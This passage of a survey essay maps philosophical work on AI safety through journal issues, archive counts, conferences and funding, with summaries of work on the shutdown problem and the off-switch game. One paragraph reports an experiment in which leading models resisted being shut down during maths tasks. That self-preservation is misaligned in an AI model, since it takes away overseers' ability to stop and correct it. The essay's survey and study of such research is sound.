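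The first volume, from 2025, opens with a target article, a long paper that a journal publishes together with commentaries by other philosophers and a reply. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* had treated Chalmers's article on the singularity in much the same way. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these premises must be false, and they describe four main ways that could happen:

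- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- People ban the research.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us.
- We reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals.

Setting the argument out like this makes it easier for critics to say which part they dispute. Rory Svarc's commentary defends alignment, the third route. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred write about using automation to protect humanity, Dung discusses how to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and Kate Vredenburgh discusses types of risk and the precautionary principle. The reply to all four commentaries came out on 25 December 2025. In an ordinary journal, the critics, and then the authors in reply, would probably have had to submit separate discussion notes and wait for referees.

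The format inflates publication counts. Nine of the volume's eleven papers come from this exchange or from one between Steffen Koch and Mitchell Green about whether language models can refer to things.

Many of the authors also have ties to the journal. Cappelen, Green and Andrea Sauchelli sit on its advisory board, and between them they wrote or co-wrote four of the papers. Löhr also thanks Dung for his advice. This is normal for a new journal, which can't yet count on submissions from strangers, but it means the volume mostly reflects the interests of people close to its founders. Cappelen is also editor-in-chief of *Inquiry*, so at least one generalist journal has an editor who writes about AI safety.

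### What archives and indexes count

PhilArchive and its sister site PhilPapers sort philosophical work into categories. The AI safety category had 283 entries in a list from around early 2025. Its parent category on PhilArchive, *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, has 16,998. If both numbers come from about the same time, AI safety makes up less than 2 per cent of the entries on philosophy of AI.

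Both totals include work that no journal has reviewed. The AI safety list opens with 17 manuscripts, seven of them written or co-written by Alexey Turchin. Some of the 17 are drafts of papers that journals later published, such as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?*, so a count of only published work depends on when it is made. The category also includes some odd fits, such as a paper on patents for machine inventions and another on whether longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, makes sense in an infinite universe.

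Searching PhilArchive for "AI safety" gives worse results. Of the first 50, 29 are manuscripts. Only one of the 50, Bradley and Saad's, is a research paper from what looks like an ordinary issue of a generalist philosophy journal. Four are by P. A. Lopez, who argues for giving rights to AI systems, and one paper, by Jonathan Gropper, appears twice. Others include the prologue to a book called *God is REAL and Answers YOUR Prayers* and papers on food safety and on detecting motorcyclists without helmets.

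The total number of results isn't reliable either. PhilArchive returns 989 results for "AI safety", and its *Results for 'AI risks'* page gives the same number. Two different searches are unlikely to match exactly by chance, so 989 is probably close to the most the site will return. The 973 results for "AI Risk" may reflect the same limit.

Citation counts don't show which papers are good. The most cited of the 50 results, with 44 citations on PhilArchive, is a report on AI welfare that the site lists as a manuscript. The second most cited, with 14, is about food safety. *What Is AI Safety?* has three. Newer papers have had less time to be cited. Computer scientists also cite one another far more than philosophers do, so an article that both groups cite will look more important to philosophy than it is.

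Searching by publishers' subject tags can miss relevant papers. The tags for *What Is AI Safety?*, which tries to define the field, include "Chemical Safety" and "Symbolic AI" but not "AI safety". Southan, Ward and Semler's paper on whether AI systems preserve their goals does have the "AI safety" tag.

A better method adjusts for the fact that philosophers now publish more on almost everything. In *Discussion Arcs for Topics and Philosophers*, Schwitzgebel (2026) searched the Philosopher's Index, a database of philosophy publications. He counted the articles with a given term in the title, abstract or keywords, in blocks of about five years from 1940 to 2025. He then divided each count by the number of articles from the same years with at least one of nine common words, such as "ethics", "mind" or "logic", in the title or abstract. That reference set grew from 457 articles in 1940–1945 to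 33,552 in 2016–2020, so a term that appeared in 336 articles in the later period would score about 1 per cent.

Schwitzgebel found a recent surge in mentions of "artificial intelligence", after a smaller peak in the late 1980s. This is good evidence that philosophers are writing more about AI relative to other topics, but it doesn't measure work on safety in particular. The last block of data covers 2021 to 2025, so it can't show whether the rise began before or after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Applying the same method to "AI safety" would undercount safety research, because some of it doesn't use the phrase. Bales's abstract, for instance, discusses takeover and disempowerment without mentioning "AI safety".

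### The much larger count outside philosophy

The largest count of AI safety research covers mostly computer science. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312 per cent over that period, but AI safety still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research because the rest of the field grew too. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, gave about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, with almost the same growth rate and the same share.

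ETO has since updated its data to cover 2019 to 2024, with the AI safety figures broken down by country. It counts 11,829 AI safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. For AI research as a whole, it counts 459,932 articles with a Chinese affiliation, or 25 per cent, which implies about 1.8 million. On this rough estimate, AI safety accounts for about 3 per cent of AI research articles.

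That suggests a rise from 2 per cent, but both numbers are rounded, and some of the rise may come from changes to the data. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says the new edition uses more accurate information about authors' affiliations and a larger set of research fields. The three editions also cover overlapping years, so the difference between 45,000 and 56,000 is not the number of articles that came out in 2024.

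Between 2019 and 2024, AI safety research output rose by 66 per cent in the United States, 365 per cent in China and 1,481 per cent in India, which must have started from very little. AI research as a whole grew by 35 per cent in the United States, so safety research grew nearly twice as fast.

These figures are software estimates, and how ETO built the software matters when counting philosophy papers. Staff labelled a set of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to pick out AI safety work. They kept a rule only if at least 74 per cent of the articles it picked out were about AI safety. They used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set and ran it on the English-language AI articles in their collection.

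The labeling guidelines make philosophy papers less likely to be counted, even when they are plainly about AI safety. According to ETO, an article is less likely to qualify if it mainly reframes a problem or defines questions for future research, and an article whose relevance to AI is unclear should be left out. Bales's paper on takeover might well not qualify, since it mostly explains what we would need to know before estimating the risk. Many papers in philosophy journals would therefore be missing from ETO's total of 56,000, so they can't simply be treated as a tiny fraction of it.

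## Which subfields of philosophy took up AI safety most?

Ethics and decision theory took up AI safety most, going by the July 2025 issue of *Philosophical Studies*. Of its 22 papers, eight are mainly ethics or political philosophy and six are mainly decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcomes. Decision theory probably contributed more relative to its size, since it is one of the smaller parts of philosophy and ethics is one of the largest.

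The table groups papers by the theory or question that matters most in each. Its titles come from Digitale Bibliotheek, and some are shortened. A little over half of the papers were assigned a main heading based on their abstracts. The rest were assigned one based on their titles and what other philosophers write about them, so one or two may be in the wrong place.

| First author | Paper | Main heading | Second heading |
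|---|---|---|---|
| Bales | Will AI avoid exploitation? | Decision theory | |
| Gallow | Instrumental divergence | Decision theory | Existential risk |
| Goldstein | Shutdown-seeking AI | Decision theory | |
| Neth | Off-switching not guaranteed | Decision theory | |
| Sharadin | Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence | Decision theory | Ethics |
| Thornley | The shutdown problem | Decision theory | |
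| D'Alessandro | Deontology and safe artificial intelligence | Ethics | |
| Gabriel | A matter of principle? | Ethics | |
| Hong | Group prioritarianism: why AI should not replace humanity | Ethics | |
| Lloyd | Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining | Ethics | Decision theory |
| Long | Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare? | Ethics | Mind |
| Tarsney | Deception and manipulation in generative AI | Ethics | Language |
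| Tubert | Existentialist risk and value misalignment | Ethics | |
| Zhi-Xuan | Beyond preferences in AI alignment | Ethics | Decision theory |
| Boudry | The selfish machine? | Science | Existential risk |
| Levinstein | Still no lie detector for language models | Mind | |
| Millière | Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment | Mind | Ethics |
| Rudolph | Bias, machine learning, and conceptual engineering | Language | Ethics |
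| Cappelen | AI safety: a climb to Armageddon? | Existential risk | Decision theory |
| Kasirzadeh | Two types of AI existential risk | Existential risk | |
| Thorstad | Against the singularity hypothesis | Existential risk | |
| Harding | What is AI safety? | Definition of the field | Language |

Half of the papers also fit a second heading. Sharadin, according to his abstract on PhilArchive, argues that Bostrom's case for shared intermediate goals needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Philosophers developed such accounts largely in debates about reasons for action, which belong to ethics as much as to decision theory. Lloyd asks whose values an AI system should follow when people disagree, which is a question in political philosophy, but bargaining theory is closely related to decision theory. Gallow's method is decision-theoretic, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne credit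 him with showing that some traditional arguments for instrumental convergence may fail if we know nothing about an AI system's goals, a result that bears directly on existential risk.

| Heading | Main heading only | Every heading that fits | Papers that fit no other heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and political philosophy | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Decision theory | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Mind, language and science | 4 | 7 | 1 |
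| Existential risk | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Definition of the field | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The order of the top two is therefore uncertain. If the papers by Lloyd, Zhi-Xuan and Cappelen were counted as decision theory, that subfield would lead ethics by nine papers to six. Mind, language and science could overtake both only if every doubtful case were counted there. Existential risk is a topic rather than a subfield, and people from several subfields write about it. Kasirzadeh, for instance, contrasts a sudden catastrophe with a slow accumulation of smaller disruptions, which doesn't require any one philosophical specialism.

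### A conference with no decision theory

A second sample gives a very different result. The Conference on Philosophy of AI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025) has 28 abstracts from a meeting that October. Eight are mainly on ethics or political philosophy, seven on philosophy of mind, five on philosophy of language, four on philosophy of science and four on epistemology. None is mainly on decision theory. The closest is by Tobias Henschen, who models decisions about loans and pretrial release as maximising a payoff subject to a fairness constraint. None of the 28 abstracts or 23 poster titles is about shutdown or human extinction.

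The conference covered philosophy of AI in general, so this suggests that decision theorists are prominent only where safety is the subject, not that they had lost interest in it. Philosophers of mind and language write a great deal about AI, but most of those at the conference asked whether chatbots think, mean what they say or make assertions. Only Rayane El Masri and Aaron Snoswell's talk, on care ethics, was mainly about alignment. Several others would count as AI safety on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, such as Jakob Ohlhorst's talk on delusions that chatbots induce in users.

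The eight research papers that seem to come from ordinary journal issues also contain little decision theory. Only one is mainly about rational choice, the paper by Southan, Ward and Semler on whether a rational AI would preserve its goals. The special issue may therefore make decision theory look like a larger share of AI safety work in philosophy than it is.

### Off switches, fair principles and lie detectors

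Decision theorists took up AI safety through the shutdown problem. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) calls it "not so much a philosophical problem as it is an engineering problem", but thinks philosophers are well placed to help. He expects a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that agents meeting those conditions will let us shut them down, and a way to train such agents. Decision theorists have experience with the first two.

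In his first theorem, an agent expects its shutdown button to be pressed with probability *g* if it does nothing. Trying to prevent this lowers the probability to *f*, and trying to cause it raises the probability to *h*. Suppose the agent prefers the outcome it expects if it keeps running. Preventing shutdown raises its chance of that outcome from 1 − *g* to 1 − *f*, so an agent that favours better chances of better outcomes will interfere. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers to be off will try to get the button pressed. Two further theorems suggest that useful agents will often have such preferences, and that patient ones will accept a loss now to control the button later.

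A designer can be sure of avoiding this only by building an agent that violates one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley's later proposal uses incomplete preferences, which means that for some pairs of outcomes, the agent neither prefers one nor rates them as equally good. For example, a student might be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, and a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't settle it. Decision theorists had studied such preferences long before they were applied to AI. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies the idea to a formal model of an AI assistant that receives shutdown instructions.

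In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three other computer scientists argued that a robot designed to satisfy a person's preferences, but unsure what they are, should let that person switch it off, because the person's decision gives it useful information. Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) compares this argument with a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information. Neth examines what happens when those conditions fail, and a case where they hold but the robot still shouldn't defer.

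In that case, a robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If it asks and she always answers in line with her preferences, she approves nine times out of ten, and the approved bookings are worth 45 on average. The value of asking is 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, so the robot should ask. But if her answer is misleading with probability *e*, the value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41*e*, and once *e* passes about 1.2 per cent, the robot does better by booking without asking.

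Ethicists had theories about how people who disagree can live under common rules. Contractualism, for example, holds roughly that an action is right if it follows principles that we could justify to everyone they affect. Gabriel and Keeling take a similar approach to choosing values for AI. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford, Gabriel criticises the familiar views that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. He argues that both provide too little guidance when a system affects many parties, and give too little weight to the need to justify its behaviour to them. An AI agent that screens tenants, for instance, might do exactly what the landlord intends and still treat applicants in a way that nobody could justify to them.

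Other ethicists drew on different theories. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract, applies John Broome's 1990 account of fairness, on which we should respect people's claims in proportion to their strength. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that an AI system could follow a moral theory based on duties and prohibitions and still be dangerous. Such theories look like good rules for machines because many ethicists accept them, logicians have already formalised parts of them, and they forbid many kinds of harm. But where morality and safety conflict over a possible catastrophe, D'Alessandro would put safety first, partly because we couldn't reverse extinction if we had given the machine the wrong morality.

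Philosophers of mind had theories of belief, and building a lie detector for language models requires one. To lie is roughly to assert something you believe to be false, so the detector has to identify what the model believes. Researchers try to do this with probes, small programs trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. In their abstract for the Conference on Philosophy of AI, Andre Curtis-Trudel and Preston Lennon consider the view that a belief is an internal representation with the right content. They argue that neither probes nor experiments that alter a model's internal states have found such representations in the best current models. If so, a probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something else, such as how often people write similar sentences. Levinstein's paper in the special issue is about the same kind of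 lie detector.

Philosophers of science have examined AI safety research itself. One paper on PhilArchive applies the long-running debate about values in science to experimental alignment research. It concludes that values strongly influence this research and that researchers manage that influence badly.

### Which traditions are missing

None of the 22 papers is mainly history of philosophy, aesthetics or work in a non-Western tradition. Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen come closest to continental philosophy, the mostly French and German tradition that includes existentialism. They argue that making AI safe conflicts with making it as generally capable as people, because people can make "existential choices" that transform who they are. A machine with that ability could presumably abandon the values its designers gave it.

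The October conference had a little more variety. Speakers used Aristotle on friendship and Wittgenstein on forms of life, and two posters were about hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, but none of these talks or posters was mainly about safety. At another meeting that year, according to FAU's *Agentic AI* (2025), Zhang Yiwen of Tsinghua University spoke on Buddhist precepts as constraints on AI agents. PhilArchive also has a manuscript on safety software built around Gandhi's principle of non-violence, and one by Ian Rios-Sialer that draws on queer theory and Black studies, perspectives that Rios-Sialer says AI scholarship often overlooks.

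Some of these gaps come from the choice of journals. *Philosophical Studies* is, according to its subtitle, a journal for philosophy in the analytic tradition, the style dominant in English-speaking departments, and *Philosophy of AI* is also analytic. A phenomenologist who writes about AI safety would probably publish elsewhere.

Others may stay away because they object to the field. The Royal Institute of Philosophy lists a lecture by Alice Crary in its journal titled "Longtermism is Ideological Cover for the Harms of AI". Someone with that view is unlikely to answer a call for papers from an organisation worried about human extinction. Aesthetics is missing from both samples, probably because philosophers of art who write about AI are more interested in creativity and authorship than in preventing harm.

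### Tools, funders, friends and inherited problems

Thornley thinks decision theorists play the part they do because they have the right tools. Those tools suit the problem as he states it, but it is less obvious that they suit existing AI. Neth admits that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) raises a related doubt about Thornley's first theorem, which assumes that an agent doesn't care for its own sake whether it has interfered with its shutdown button. Thorstad points out that some natural replies involve rejecting this assumption. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked.

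Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Clearer instructions sharply reduced resistance in two of them. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, researchers told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, even if that meant leaving the task unfinished, and the resistance disappeared. This fix didn't require decision theory. Decision theory may matter more for future agents that pursue goals more consistently, which is a reason to develop its tools but doesn't show that they already fit.

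Decision theory's tools fit the problems that philosophers took up from AI researchers. Thornley lists 12 earlier papers on shutdown and related questions, from 2015 onwards, and only the one by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson was due to appear in a philosophy journal. Most of the others came from AI researchers, who often described agents in terms of utility or reward, so a decision theorist could start on these problems without translating them. Ethicists were just as familiar with the questions about whose values AI should follow, and lawyers or political scientists could have asked them too.

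Personal networks and funding also made a difference, at least to the special issue. Four of the six decision theory papers have first authors who were fellows at the Center for AI Safety (Gallow, Goldstein, Sharadin and Thornley), compared with two of the eight ethics papers (D'Alessandro and Long). Without the fellows' papers, the issue would have six papers in ethics, four in mind, language and science, three on existential risk and two in decision theory. Thornley acknowledges funding from the Center and two other sources. He also thanks several other contributors to the issue and Nate Soares, who led the 2015 paper that posed the shutdown problem.

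The Center for AI Safety invited philosophers from a variety of backgrounds and doesn't seem to have been looking for decision theorists in particular. Most of the philosophers among its guest speakers were better known for ethics. But it wanted fellows to criticise and build on the existing conceptual work in AI safety, and *corrigibility* was among the topics they chose. As *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* explains, they also posted drafts for comment on the Alignment Forum, whose readers included people already working on these problems. So decision theory was probably useful because of the problems the fellows inherited from earlier AI safety work, and so many papers used it at once because of the fellowship.

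Ethics depended much less on the fellowship. It is the most common subfield in the issue once the fellows' papers are excluded, and at the October conference if each specialism is counted separately. Decision theorists' interest didn't depend entirely on the fellowship either. Bales and Neth, who apparently weren't fellows, wrote for the issue, and Thorstad was still responding to Thornley's theorems in June 2026.

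## At which conferences do philosophers discuss AI safety?

Philosophers discuss AI safety mostly at small workshops. At the last two meetings of the main regular conference on philosophy of AI, only about one talk or poster in twenty was about alignment, loss of control or catastrophe, or connected its subject to AI safety by name. The table and the sample of journal papers both use this criterion. The table leaves out keynote lectures and relies largely on titles, so it may miss papers whose titles don't indicate their subject.

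| Meeting | Papers counted | On AI safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI, Gothenburg, September 2021 | 25 talks | 3 | 12% |
| Philosophy of Deep Learning, New York, March 2023 | 18 talks, 11 posters | 0 | 0% |
| Philosophy of AI, Erlangen, December 2023 | 29 talks, 19 posters | 2 or 3 | 4–6% |
| Three symposia on computing and AI, Enschede, July 2025 | 24 papers | 8 | 33% |
| Philosophy of AI, Amsterdam, October 2025 | 28 talks, 23 posters | 2 or 3 | 4–6% |
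| Agentic AI workshop, Erlangen, November 2025 | 10 talks | 3 | 30% |

### The Philosophy of AI conference

The Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence conference (PT-AI) began in Thessaloniki in 2011 and now takes place every two years. The 2021 meeting in Gothenburg is a useful baseline because it came before ChatGPT. PT-AI's *Conference Programme* (2021) lists 25 papers, three of them on safety: Olle Häggström on artificial general intelligence, Michael Cannon on value alignment and Roman Yampolskiy on scepticism about AI risk. Cannon was the only philosopher of the three, as Häggström is a mathematician and Yampolskiy a computer scientist.

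The next meeting, in Erlangen, had more papers, but no more of them were about safety. PhAI's *Programme* (2023) lists two posters that were clearly on the subject. Barnaby Crook's was about the risks of AI systems that behave like agents, and Kanyu Wang's, judging by its title, argued that now is not the time to prioritise existential risk from AI. Nikhil Mahant's talk on whether AI deception is really deception might also count. Another talk used the word "alignment", but to mean matching up the mathematical spaces in which AI systems represent words and images.

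Participants founded the Society for the Philosophy of AI on the first afternoon, at a 45-minute meeting open to everyone at the conference. The society charges no fees, and Löhr invites anyone who wants to join to sign up for its mailing list. Its membership figures would therefore be a poor measure of people's commitment to the field.

Hostile referees probably don't explain the shortage of safety papers. At PhAI 2023, two or three members of the programme committee reviewed each anonymous abstract of 800 to 1,000 words (Society for Philosophy of AI, *PhAI 2023*, 2023). The committee's 74 members included Häggström, Elliott Thornley and Leonard Dung, and the society marked Dung as one of a few "super-active" reviewers (Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence, *Philosophy of AI Conference (PhAI 2023)*, 2023).

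The society received 181 submissions and gives an acceptance rate of 18 per cent. That must be the rate for talks, because PhilEvents' *Philosophy of AI (PhAI) 2023* (2023) reports 32 accepted papers and 32 accepted posters. The committee accepted about 35 per cent of submissions if posters are included. Three of the talks and 13 of the posters were not in the final programme, perhaps because speakers had to attend in person.

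More likely, few people submitted papers on safety. Submissions to Erlangen closed on 22 October 2023, ten days before the deadline for the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies*, and some authors may have put the journal first. The conference and the journal issue also drew mostly different people. Of the issue's 22 first authors, only Herman Cappelen spoke at Erlangen, where he gave a keynote on whether we should trust ChatGPT's statements about itself, and none was on the Amsterdam programme two years later.

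The organisers of the Amsterdam conference asked for short papers of 3,000 to 4,000 words instead of abstracts, which favoured people who already had a draft. Rayane El Masri and Aaron Snoswell's paper on care ethics and alignment is listed as a talk in the book of abstracts but only as a poster in the final programme (PhAI 2025). Claas Beger's poster compared ways of aligning AI with goals, values and roles.

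None of the Amsterdam talks was clearly about safety. The closest was by Iwan Williams and eight colleagues, who argued that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by finding the causal mechanisms inside it, needs philosophers to clarify its concepts and examine its methods.

One of the three keynotes, Markus Kneer's opening lecture on alignment, was about safety. Keynotes matter to a young field because everyone can attend them, whereas other talks run in parallel. But choosing Kneer is weak evidence that the organisers planned to feature safety. The call for papers on PhilEvents, *Biannual Conference on the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), had announced John Danaher, Keith Frankish and Emily Sullivan as keynote speakers, and only Sullivan was still on the final programme.

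Much more of the Amsterdam meeting counts as AI safety on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition. At least six of the 28 abstracts in the book are about preventing or understanding harm from AI. For example, Linus Ta Lun Huang and Ting-An Lin discuss systems that, even when they seem harmless, reinforce oppressive ideas of what is normal. Sonja Spoerl and her colleagues discuss the distress of people who can't make sense of what an AI system did to them. Four more abstracts are doubtful, so the share is between 21 and 36 per cent.

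Under the narrower rule, the share fell from 12 per cent in Gothenburg to about 5 per cent at the next two meetings. The numbers are too small to establish a decline, since Gothenburg's share would have been 4 per cent if two of its three safety speakers had not attended. Still, nothing at the conference suggests that safety was taking up more of philosophy of AI between 2021 and 2025.

### Philosophers and machine learning researchers in New York

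The Philosophy of Deep Learning conference, held at New York University in March 2023, deliberately left out safety. Block, Chalmers and Millière (2023) write in the conference booklet, *The Philosophy of Deep Learning*, that they will focus on the philosophy of cognitive science "rather than on topics in AI ethics and safety". Chalmers had done much to get philosophers thinking about superintelligence, so he presumably didn't think safety was unimportant. He and his co-organisers wanted to know what neural networks can do and whether they work anything like human minds.

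Jacqueline Harding, Robert Long, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Raphaël Millière and Justin Tiehen all presented work in New York, and all soon wrote or co-wrote papers on AI safety in the *Philosophical Studies* issue. Although the New York conference had no safety papers, it had more of that issue's authors than the Erlangen and Amsterdam conferences, which did have safety papers.

Some of the work was also useful for safety, whether or not it was labelled as safety research. Harding proposed three conditions for when part of a language model represents a property of the text the model is processing: the part carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the part can sometimes misrepresent the property. The second condition matters for lie detectors, since a probe may find information about truth that the model never uses.

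Machine learning researchers played a large part in the conference. Before it began, Yann LeCun of Meta and two colleagues debated Chalmers and two others on whether language models need sensory experience to understand anything. Five of the 35 people who debated or presented work listed an affiliation with Meta, Google, DeepMind or Microsoft. All four keynote speakers at Erlangen that December came from universities.

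Less established philosophers could also take part. In their call for abstracts, the organisers offered a few short talks and poster places, encouraged graduate students to apply and promised blind review. A poster session is very useful to a student in a new field, since a researcher from an AI company may point out a technical mistake before a referee sees it.

Later conferences cover similar topics and give more attention to safety. PhilML's *Philosophy of Machine Learning Conference*, an annual meeting in Munich, invites philosophers and "philosophically inclined machine learning researchers" and is open to mathematical detail. Its call for a meeting on 7 to 9 October, apparently in 2026, lists alignment and safety among six examples of issues that the newest AI models raise. A graduate workshop takes place the day before.

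The Institute of Philosophy in London planned a two-day meeting on reasoning and agency in AI for May 2026. PhilEvents' *Philosophy of AI Conference 2026* (2026) lists keynotes by the philosopher Paul Boghossian and by Murray Shanahan of DeepMind. The organisers describe the theme as AI systems that interact with people and sometimes stand in for them, which could easily include safety but doesn't have to. Philosophers also meet machine learning researchers at machine learning conferences, as in the workshop *Philosophy of AI in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) at ICML, one of the field's leading conferences.

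### Workshops

A workshop lets a few organisers devote a day or two to AI safety or a closely related subject. They often choose speakers from short abstracts or invite people they know. Refereeing is usually lighter than at a large conference, so a place on the programme is weaker evidence of a paper's quality, but speakers get an audience that has read the same literature. The University of Hong Kong hosted one such workshop, on benchmarking, in March 2024.

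The AI & Humanity Lab also organized a 2025 workshop for philosophers and people from AI laboratories. The lab's *PHAI 3 Manual* (2025) lists Chaochao Lu of the Shanghai AI Lab and Zheng Zhang of an Amazon Web Services lab in Shanghai among the participants. Yue Zhu spoke on whether AI welfare can be reconciled with AI safety, a question that Long and his co-authors also ask in the *Philosophical Studies* issue. Hua Shen discussed how to measure the influence that people and language models have on each other's values. Another speaker went beyond safety in the narrow sense and discussed whether the injustice of language models is structural.

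The Moral and Legal AI Alignment symposium kept more closely to one subject. It met in July 2025 in Enschede, the Netherlands, as part of a larger conference on philosophy of computing. The proceedings, published by AISB (2025), a British society for AI research, contain eight papers from this symposium, nine from one on AI and animals, and seven from one on medical AI. The alignment papers fill about 110 of the roughly 150 pages because most contributions to the other two are short abstracts.

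Several of the eight papers deal with disagreement about values. Parris Haynes and Phillip Honenberger review reasons and methods for making alignment pluralist, and Simon Münker gives language models moral questionnaires to test them for cultural bias. The organisers, Bertram Lomfeld and Daniel Hromada, wrote the editorial and two of the papers. They called the symposium the "0th", evidently hoping to hold more. The title also shows how far the vocabulary of alignment has spread, since much of this work could have appeared under "machine ethics" ten years earlier.

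The workshop on agentic AI that began in Erlangen on 21 November 2025 had a broader theme. PAIR, the university's centre for philosophy and AI, introduced it with examples of assistants that can book a trip across three countries or act as tutors and companions (PAIR, 2025). Three of the ten abstracts were mainly about safety. The number rises to six or seven if one also counts harms such as users' distress when an update changes a chatbot they are attached to.

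Leonard Dung and Florian Mai's abstract is an example of what a specialised workshop can do that a general one probably can't. They start from defence in depth, the strategy of using several safety techniques so that one can work when another fails. If three techniques each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all three fail together one time in ten, so the second and third add no protection.

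Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against ten conditions that might make them fail, and found that many techniques share weaknesses. Very high capabilities or very rapid progress might make all but one fail, and that one only works for systems quite unlike today's. Listeners who had never heard of training models on human feedback would have needed most of the talk to learn what the techniques were.

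The two other safety talks were more conceptual. Federico Faroldi argued that the usual notion of risk, the probability and severity of a foreseeable harm, assumes a product has an intended purpose, which a general-purpose agent may lack. He proposed measuring an agent's risk by the expected difference between its behaviour and an aligned agent's. Dezhi Luo warned that an agent able to form beliefs about itself might form ones its designers did not intend, and might also become something we can treat wrongly.

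Workshops devoted to safety were still uncommon in 2025. The July newsletter that Pattison edited announced eight events for philosophers of computing, and none had AI safety as its main theme. Only the description of AIES, an interdisciplinary conference on AI, ethics and society, mentioned alignment.

### General philosophy meetings

Specialist meetings can't show whether other philosophers are interested in AI safety. The American Philosophical Association (APA) holds three divisional meetings a year, where philosophers of every kind present work. The main programmes combine refereed papers with invited symposia, and affiliated groups add their own sessions. A refereed paper on AI safety would be better evidence of wide interest than a group session that AI specialists had arranged for one another. The table has no APA figures for 2020 to 2026, which is its most serious gap, particularly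 for the United States.

AI safety was also a topic at more general meetings before ChatGPT, though often a minor one. The MANCEPT Workshops, an annual meeting for political theorists, had a panel on governing AI in September 2021. In the call (PhilEvents, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2021), Markus Furendal mentions the debate about how to control a "superintelligent" system, but only after bias and the legitimacy of opaque decisions. That July, CEPE/IACAP (2021), a joint conference on computing and philosophy, had opened with a session called "Risks of AI". Its first paper was about assessing ethical risks, and the speakers may not have discussed catastrophe.

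By 2026 philosophers were discussing AI at meetings on quite different subjects. At the July conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, listed by AAP (2026), Adam Andreotta argued that AI does not threaten our general authority when we speak about our own minds. Another speaker discussed generative AI and religious choices, but neither talk was about safety. A philosophy of science conference the same year came closer, with a session on mechanistic interpretability. In an abstract published by NTU, a university in Singapore, Kristian Barman and André Curtis-Trudel describe interpretability as a research programme in machine learning and AI safety, and ask what is mechanistic about it. A philosopher of science could answer that using the field's existing work on mechanisms, without first deciding whether AI is dangerous.

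## Who funds this research, and which universities host it?

A few foundations worried about catastrophe from AI paid philosophers to start working on AI safety, and universities and public funders now pay several of them. The best-documented case is the Center for AI Safety's Philosophy Fellowship. In February 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for it, which Good Ventures lists as *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplies much of the money that Open Philanthropy gives away.

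### What $1.4 million bought

*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered PhD students and postdocs $60,000 each, plus student fees and a housing stipend, to work full-time on conceptual problems in AI safety from January to August 2023, though several of the people who took part were already professors. Answering questions under the announcement, Zhang explained that fellows could continue their own research during working hours only if it was close to what the Center for AI Safety wanted, and would have to do any other research in their free time.

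Thirteen guest speakers addressed the fellows. Four were machine learning researchers, two of them from DeepMind, and the other nine were philosophers or ethicists, including Shelly Kagan and L. A. Paul of Yale and Lara Buchak of Princeton. A guest lecture takes little time, so giving one is weak evidence that a speaker planned to work on AI safety. The speakers' involvement may still have reassured junior philosophers that the subject was respectable.

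The Center for AI Safety credits the fellows with "eighteen original papers" on its website, but its end-of-year newsletter, *AISN #28* (2023), gives a total of 21 and also mentions two books and three workshops at philosophy conferences. The Center's news and the fellows' web pages identify 15 papers that seem to be among those counted. At least ten of them appeared in journals.

| Paper | Fellows who wrote it | Journal |
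|---|---|---|
| AI Language Models Cannot Replace Human Research Participants | Harding, D'Alessandro, Laskowski, Long | *AI & Society*, 2023 |
| Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe | Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini | *AI & Society*, 2023 |
| Predicting and Preferring | Sharadin | *Inquiry*, 2023 |
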